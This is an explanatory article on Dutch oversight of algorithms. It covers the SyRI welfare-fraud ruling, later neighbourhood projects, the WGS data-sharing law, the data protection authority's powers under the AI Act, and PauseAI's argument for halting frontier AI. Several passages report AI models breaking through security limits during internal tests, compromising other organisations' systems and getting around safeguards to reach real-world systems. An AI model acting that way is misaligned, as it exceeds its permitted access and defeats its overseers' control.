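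Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, supported the claimants with a written submission. He warned that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society", according to the American Society of International Law.

The claimants argued that SyRI stigmatised poor neighbourhoods. For example, if 2 per cent of households commit fraud in both a rich and a poor district, but inspectors visit only the poor one, they will find fraud only there, and the results will seem to confirm that the district is a problem. SyRI's law could have made this worse, because it required the minister to evaluate the risk model using feedback from the agencies, and that feedback came only from the districts they had chosen.

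The court accepted part of this argument. It found a real risk that SyRI would connect data in ways that reflected prejudice, for example against poorer people or migrants, even if nobody intended this. Because the model was secret, the judges could not assess whether the safeguards reduced that risk enough. The analysts' check for false positives did not satisfy the judges, since outsiders did not know how the analysts made their selection.

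The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. Its judgment does not compare error rates between groups, and the court said that using SyRI only in problem districts does not necessarily breach Article 8. The risk of bias made verification more important, but the ruling does not depend on proof that bias occurred.

### What the ruling changed in law

The court declared that Section 65 of the SUWI Act and Chapter 5a of the decree were not binding on four of the claimant organisations and the people they represent. One of these organisations, Privacy First, represents all citizens of the Netherlands, so in practice the declaration applied well beyond the organisations' own members.

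The other claims failed. The court refused to make the State disclose the risk models, pointing the claimants to a separate administrative procedure, and found the demand to destroy all SyRI data too general. It declared the claims of two well-known writers inadmissible because they had not shown that SyRI was likely to have processed their data. The court did not order the State to stop using SyRI, although Alston's statement that day, reproduced in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), announced an "immediate halt". The practical result was much the same, since the State could no longer rely on the law.

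The court had already found enough to reject the law under Article 8, so it did not decide whether the law was clear and foreseeable enough to count as a proper legal basis. It also did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision, which the GDPR generally prohibits when it significantly affects a person.

The court upheld Section 64 of the SUWI Act, which allows agencies to exchange data in joint projects against fraud, finding that it did not breach Article 8 when viewed separately.

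### A ban on such systems, or on badly safeguarded laws?

The ruling can be read broadly, as a judgment against risk profiling in welfare, or narrowly, as the rejection of one law because its safeguards were poor, in which case parliament may legislate again. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* takes the broad view and presents the ruling as a precedent that finally holds such practices to account. Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020), in the legal case note *Annotatie SyRI*, head their discussion with the law's failure to meet the principles of transparency, purpose limitation (collecting data for a specific purpose) and data minimisation (using no more data than that purpose needs).

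The text of the judgment favours the narrow reading. The court said that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8, and it distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which Dutch judges had accepted risk profiles. Those cases involved limited sets of data and profiles with objective criteria. Even the claimants' letter to the cabinet, Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), describes the core of the ruling as a lack of limits and effective safeguards.

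Even on the narrow reading, the government would have had to do more than publish SyRI's indicators, because the court also objected to the quantity of data and the absence of independent review. A system that links almost everything the state knows about a person would need very strong safeguards, and it's possible that no practical set would be enough.

The State did not appeal, partly because SyRI had not been shown to work against fraud, as the claimants had argued. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), Van Ark wrote that no SyRI projects were running and that the ministry would not consider new requests. Van Ark planned to develop a new instrument with better safeguards, in line with the narrow reading.

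The decision not to appeal also meant that no higher Dutch court reviewed the reasoning. Alston had predicted a "strong legal precedent for other courts to follow", but a district court's judgment does not bind other courts, which follow it only if they find it persuasive.

### Neighbourhood checks without SyRI

Digital Freedom Fund reported that the ruling soon led the Dutch employment agency to begin reviewing its own fraud systems and many municipal councils to question the legality of local ones.

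Joint neighbourhood projects continued, however. For *The Algorithm Addiction*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and its partner Argos obtained documents on projects that the LSI had coordinated in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods. The listed risk indicators let agencies flag a single mother who had a baby while on welfare, or a resident with a partner abroad. One risk model was the algorithm that the benefits authorities had used in the childcare benefits affair, in which they wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Tijmen Wisman, who chaired one of the organisations that had sued over SyRI, said that after the ruling "these practices simply continued".

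In *Brief van de Ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2023), the ministers answered that the LSI's cooperation rests on Section 64. This answer is incomplete, because the court's approval of Section 64 as a general basis for sharing data does not make every project under it lawful. A secret risk model raises the same problem of verification whichever section the agencies cite.

The ministers paused new neighbourhood projects in 2023 while they prepared a new privacy assessment, but let existing ones continue. An outside review then found that the LSI had not taken enough measures to prevent discrimination. The agencies had no way to monitor whether seemingly neutral criteria flagged some groups too often. In November 2024 the minister reported in *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2024) that the remaining neighbourhood projects had ended and that no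 new ones would start while the LSI was working on the recommendations.

### The law that critics call "Super SyRI"

Parliament meanwhile passed a broader law on data sharing, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS). It took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). They deal with organised crime, the integrity of the financial sector, hidden assets, and complex cases involving both care and crime, such as domestic violence. The WGS therefore does not simply replace SyRI, which targeted benefits, taxes and labour law.

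The coalition that won the SyRI case named the bill "Super SyRI" because it allows databases, including those of companies, to be linked on an even larger scale, Privacy First explained. The Dutch data protection authority urged the Senate in 2021 to reject the bill. The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, warned of "unlimited surveillance by an unlimited number of parties", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA urges Senate to reject Data Processing by Partnerships Act*. The government replied that the law and its accompanying decree would add safeguards.

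The final text, Staatsblad's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), deals with several of the court's objections to SyRI:

| Issue | SyRI law | WGS |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Secret | Partnerships must publicly explain the patterns and indicators "or other underlying logic" |
| Algorithms | Room for self-learning models | No algorithms whose outcomes people cannot trace and check |
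| Review | Each agency assessed its own data | A committee advises on lawfulness; regular privacy audits go to the data protection authority |
| Storage | Up to two years | Normally up to five years |
| Participants | Public bodies | Public bodies and some private parties |

The WGS is much stronger than the SyRI law on transparency. Its duty to explain indicators also weakens the State's earlier argument for secrecy, since organised criminals have more means to game a system than most people on benefits. But a partnership might meet that duty with a description too general to help the woman in the invented example contest her score.

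The law is weaker on independent review. The participants set up the committee that judges whether their data processing is lawful, and its role is advisory. The audits give the data protection authority information that it did not automatically receive under SyRI, but they check compliance periodically and do not provide independent approval of each analysis beforehand. The Hague court had criticised SyRI for lacking such prior review.

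On 20 November 2026 the government sent parliament a review by the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners of how the WGS is working in practice (1848.nl, *Invoeringstoets Wet gegevensverwerkingen door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs)*, 2026). The firm had also co-written the review that found the LSI's protection against discrimination inadequate.

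## Supervising algorithms and calling for a pause: the Dutch data protection authority and PauseAI

The organisations that fought SyRI had to take the State to court and wait almost two years for a judgment. A supervisor can start an investigation itself and, where the law allows, order an organisation to stop using a system. The campaign group PauseAI thinks even that kind of intervention would come too late for the most powerful AI systems, and wants governments to halt their development.

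In September 2026 a Dutch senator asked the government which Dutch and European bodies may investigate, limit or immediately end a threat from an autonomous AI system, and under which laws (Nicolaï, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). For AI that makes decisions about people in the Netherlands, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority in The Hague, holds much of this power.

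### How the benefits affair led to an algorithm supervisor

In the childcare benefits affair, the Dutch tax administration often treated small paperwork errors as fraud. It made many parents repay all the benefit they had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It also used a model that scored each application for risk, so that officials could examine the highest-scoring ones by hand. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score.

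The AP concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and that December the AP fined the tax administration €2.75 million. The AP had the power to act against the model but did so only after the harm was done. No Dutch body was responsible for monitoring such problems across all sectors.

The next government gave that task to the AP, which opened a directorate in January 2023 to coordinate algorithm supervision. The directorate started with €1 million a year, which the government planned to raise to €3.6 million by 2026.

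### What the AP can stop, and what it can only report

The AP has two roles today and will get a third under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Its powers vary greatly by role.

| Role | What the AP can do about an algorithm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy supervisor | Investigate, fine, and order an organisation to stop using personal data | In force |
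| Coordinator of algorithm supervision | Study risks, publish reports and bring supervisors together, but not fine anyone or give orders | In force since 2023 |
| Supervisor under the AI Act | Fine, order corrections, and suspend or prohibit a system | Waiting for a Dutch law |

The AP's privacy powers are stronger than its title suggests. The government noted in a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026), that these powers also cover plans, so the AP can step in before an organisation switches a system on. But they apply only to systems that use personal data, which includes a model that scores benefit recipients but not one that predicts which bridges need repair.

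### The AI Act and its ten Dutch supervisors

The AI Act's rules become stricter as the risk increases. The act bans a few practices, such as manipulative AI. It allows high-risk uses, for example in recruitment or in deciding who gets benefits, if the system meets requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Its transparency rules require that people be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.

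The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A program that proposes targets to an officer therefore falls outside it, however high the risk. A company that sells the same software to a hospital would have to comply for that use.

Each EU country must appoint supervisors. The Dutch government published its draft implementation act on 20 April 2026. The AP would supervise the banned practices, the transparency rules and most high-risk uses. Other supervisors would cover the sectors they already know, such as finance and medical devices. The digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) would be the central contact point and share the coordinating role with the AP.

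There would be ten supervisors, the number given in the government's letter and in *Legislative proposal* by the lawyer de Wijs (2026). The law firm Loyens & Loeff gives a total of eight but lists ten, probably because the total leaves out the two judicial officials who would supervise AI in the courts.

Under this division of work, a bank or a toy maker deals with a supervisor it already knows. But ten supervisors could interpret the same rules differently, so the draft requires them to make formal agreements on cooperation.

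The act would partly solve the problem the judges faced in the SyRI case, where they could not see the risk model. Supervisors can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. The draft text, 1848.nl's *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, would also let inspectors use a false identity to gain access to a system where their work requires it.

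Public bodies will also have to assess how certain high-risk systems affect people's rights before using them, and report the result to the AP. This duty and the other high-risk rules apply from December 2027, according to Monterie (2026) in *AP waarschuwt*. The assessment only partly meets the Hague court's objection that SyRI lacked independent prior review, because the organisation that wants to use the system does the assessment itself.

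SyRI might not have been covered by the act, because the State described it as a simple decision tree and the act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) reports that the AP has found that organisations often label AI systems as ordinary algorithms. Once the AP can enforce the act, an organisation could use that label to avoid its requirements.

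### Why the Dutch law is late

The supervisors get their powers under the AI Act only when the implementation act takes effect. The public consultation on the draft lasted six weeks, and in May the justice minister asked the Raad voor de rechtspraak (2026), the council that represents the courts, for advice. The Council of State must then advise on the bill, and both houses of parliament must approve it.

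The government has also said it can send the bill to parliament only once there is enough money for it. El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) noted in a motion of 17 November 2026, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s*, that the government had not yet reserved any money for this supervision from 2028 onwards. The bill had therefore probably not reached parliament by early December.

Because of the delay, the AP cannot yet fine companies under the AI Act for breaking the bans, which have applied since February 2025, or the transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026. If a manipulative chatbot uses personal data, the AP can still try to act under privacy law.

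The government said it wanted to design the system carefully, together with the supervisors, and accepted that the law would be late as a result. It added that the EU would probably postpone some of the deadlines anyway. This point is weak because, according to the AP, slow preparation was one of the reasons the European Commission proposed the postponement. The postponement also did not affect the bans, which were already in force.

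### The AP's findings in 2026

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) called for faster preparation in its half-yearly report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), dated February and presented in March. The report rates how well the Netherlands is managing algorithms in nine areas. The AP judged progress insufficient in four (powers for supervisors, technical standards, the registration of algorithms, and learning from incidents), up from two the previous summer. It wants public bodies to be required soon to register their algorithms.

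One of the report's examples is an online assessment that compares job applicants and gives the employer more detailed results than it gives the applicant. Applicants rejected because of a score can hardly contest it without seeing it. People flagged by SyRI had the same difficulty.

These ratings are the AP's own judgement, and it has an interest in saying that the new powers it is waiting for are overdue. But the government does not dispute that the law is late.

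The AP's privacy powers produced more concrete results. The AP has kept the tax administration under special supervision since 2024, and in November 2026 the government sent parliament its findings up to mid-2026 (1848.nl, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst*, 2026). The tax administration failed ten of the twelve checks, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). Two of the failures resemble problems in the benefits affair. The tax administration could not show that a person was meaningfully involved in decisions that used algorithms, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria.

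Almost five years after the AP's fine, the tax administration, which was at the centre of the benefits affair, could not demonstrate that it had solved the problem, and it expects to need several more years. Failing a check does not prove that an algorithm treated anyone unfairly, because officials may have reviewed cases properly without recording it.

The AP gets quicker results when it asks for something specific. It told the tax administration to stop putting people's citizen service numbers in payment references, and the tax administration agreed to switch to random numbers by the end of 2026, Nieuws.nl reported in *Fiscus stopt met BSN in betalingen, zegt AP* (2026). This change is much easier to make than redesigning how officials work with algorithms.

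The AP will have less money for all this. According to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026), its budget will be €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, and will fall to €49.4 million by 2030. The AP says it needs €100 million. Monterie reports no government reason for the cut, but notes that the AP already struggles to deal with privacy complaints on time. On current plans, the high-risk rules will start to apply in the month before the period begins for which the government has reserved no money to supervise them.

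### PauseAI and its protests in The Hague

The AP's new tasks will not include supervising the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the European Commission supervises those models and began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market, but it cannot order the whole industry to stop training new ones, which is what PauseAI wants.

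Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in 2023. The group demands an internationally agreed halt to training the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe. It proposes a treaty and an international agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would have to approve large training runs. Work on specialised systems, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, could continue.

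PauseAI originally proposed pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Companies have since built far more powerful systems, so governments that agreed to a pause now would have to choose a different threshold.

PauseAI took its demand to Dutch politicians with protests in The Hague on 11 August and 21 October 2023. The October protest was one of several it held in different countries shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. No independent turnout figures are known for either Hague protest, and there is no evidence that they changed Dutch policy.

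### The argument for a pause

The case for a pause has six premises:

1. Companies will probably build AI systems that outperform people at most important tasks.
2. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system does what people want, and one that does not could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction.
3. The danger can arise before a company releases the system, so rules about its use come too late.
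4. A company or country that stops alone falls behind its rivals, so the halt has to be international.
5. Governments can check whether others comply, because training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips.
6. Researchers would use the extra time to make later systems safe.

Sceptics of the first premise argue that doing well on tasks with clear answers is different from running a company or an army. This argument has weakened as AI systems have taken on longer and more varied work, though nobody can say when or whether these systems will overtake people in general.

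Whether such systems could cause a catastrophe is more contested. In December 2024 the Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator considered it very unlikely that AI would escape human control and threaten national security. They expected most harm to come from deliberate misuse. Nicolaï asked the government whether it still holds this view, because in 2026 OpenAI's models broke through their security limits during internal tests and compromised other organisations' systems. Those incidents show that a model can do serious things its developer did not intend. They fall far short of human extinction, and PauseAI's argument depends on how likely more capable models are to cause far greater harm.

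The same incidents support the claim that danger can arise before release, because they happened while OpenAI was testing its models. But they do not show that training has to stop, since companies could isolate their tests better and governments could require them to.

Competition between countries is the reason a halt would need to be international, and it is also the main obstacle to one. If stopping alone would let rivals get ahead, every country also has a reason to cheat on an agreement or stay out of it. The United States and China both endorsed the first military-AI summit text in The Hague, which required little of them, but neither signed the more practical one in 2026, and a pause would require far more.

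Inspectors could probably find the largest data centres because they use so much electricity. They would find it harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips, so a limit based on computing power would have to become stricter over time.

Even a perfectly enforced pause might not make AI safe. Safety researchers learn a lot from studying the most capable models, and a halt would leave them with the existing ones. People would also have to wait longer for benefits such as new medicines. The biggest gap is that there is no agreed test of whether a system is safe, so nobody can say what would end the pause. Supporters can reply that developers who cannot describe such a test should not be building the system. That is reasonable if the risk of catastrophe is substantial, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks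 the risk is tiny.

### What 21 countries asked for

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a joint statement on the most advanced AI models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed it, along with the European Commission. A version published in Finland a day earlier, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 20 countries, including the Netherlands, whose prime minister, Rob Jetten, signed it. The United States and China did not sign.

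The signatories share some of PauseAI's concerns. They point to AI systems that got around safeguards during testing and gained access to real-world systems, and they warn that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. But they do not ask for a pause:

| | PauseAI | The 21-country statement |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the most powerful models | Stops until developers can show that they are safe | Continues |
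| Testing | A condition for resuming | "Mandatory" before release, with independent evaluators |
| International body | Approves or refuses large training runs | States should "explore" creating one that sets standards and enables verification |
| When a model becomes too capable | Its developer may not train it | The new body would call states together |

The statement is also weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests. It is not legally binding and calls on companies to include the tests in their own safety protocols. Testing before release would not necessarily prevent incidents like those at OpenAI, which happened during testing.

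Nothing in the statement links it to PauseAI's protests three years earlier. The signatories give recent incidents and warnings from scientists and company executives as their reasons. By then some executives were also calling for a slowdown. Nicolaï cites an article from that month in the newspaper NRC in which the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, urged AI companies to slow down while they still could.

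A later text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), comes closer to PauseAI's concern about training. The Netherlands and eight other countries signed it in Paris on 9 November 2026, together with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use", and give pauses as an example. The declaration does not specify when a developer must use these mechanisms, and it gives no government the power to use them in the developer's place.
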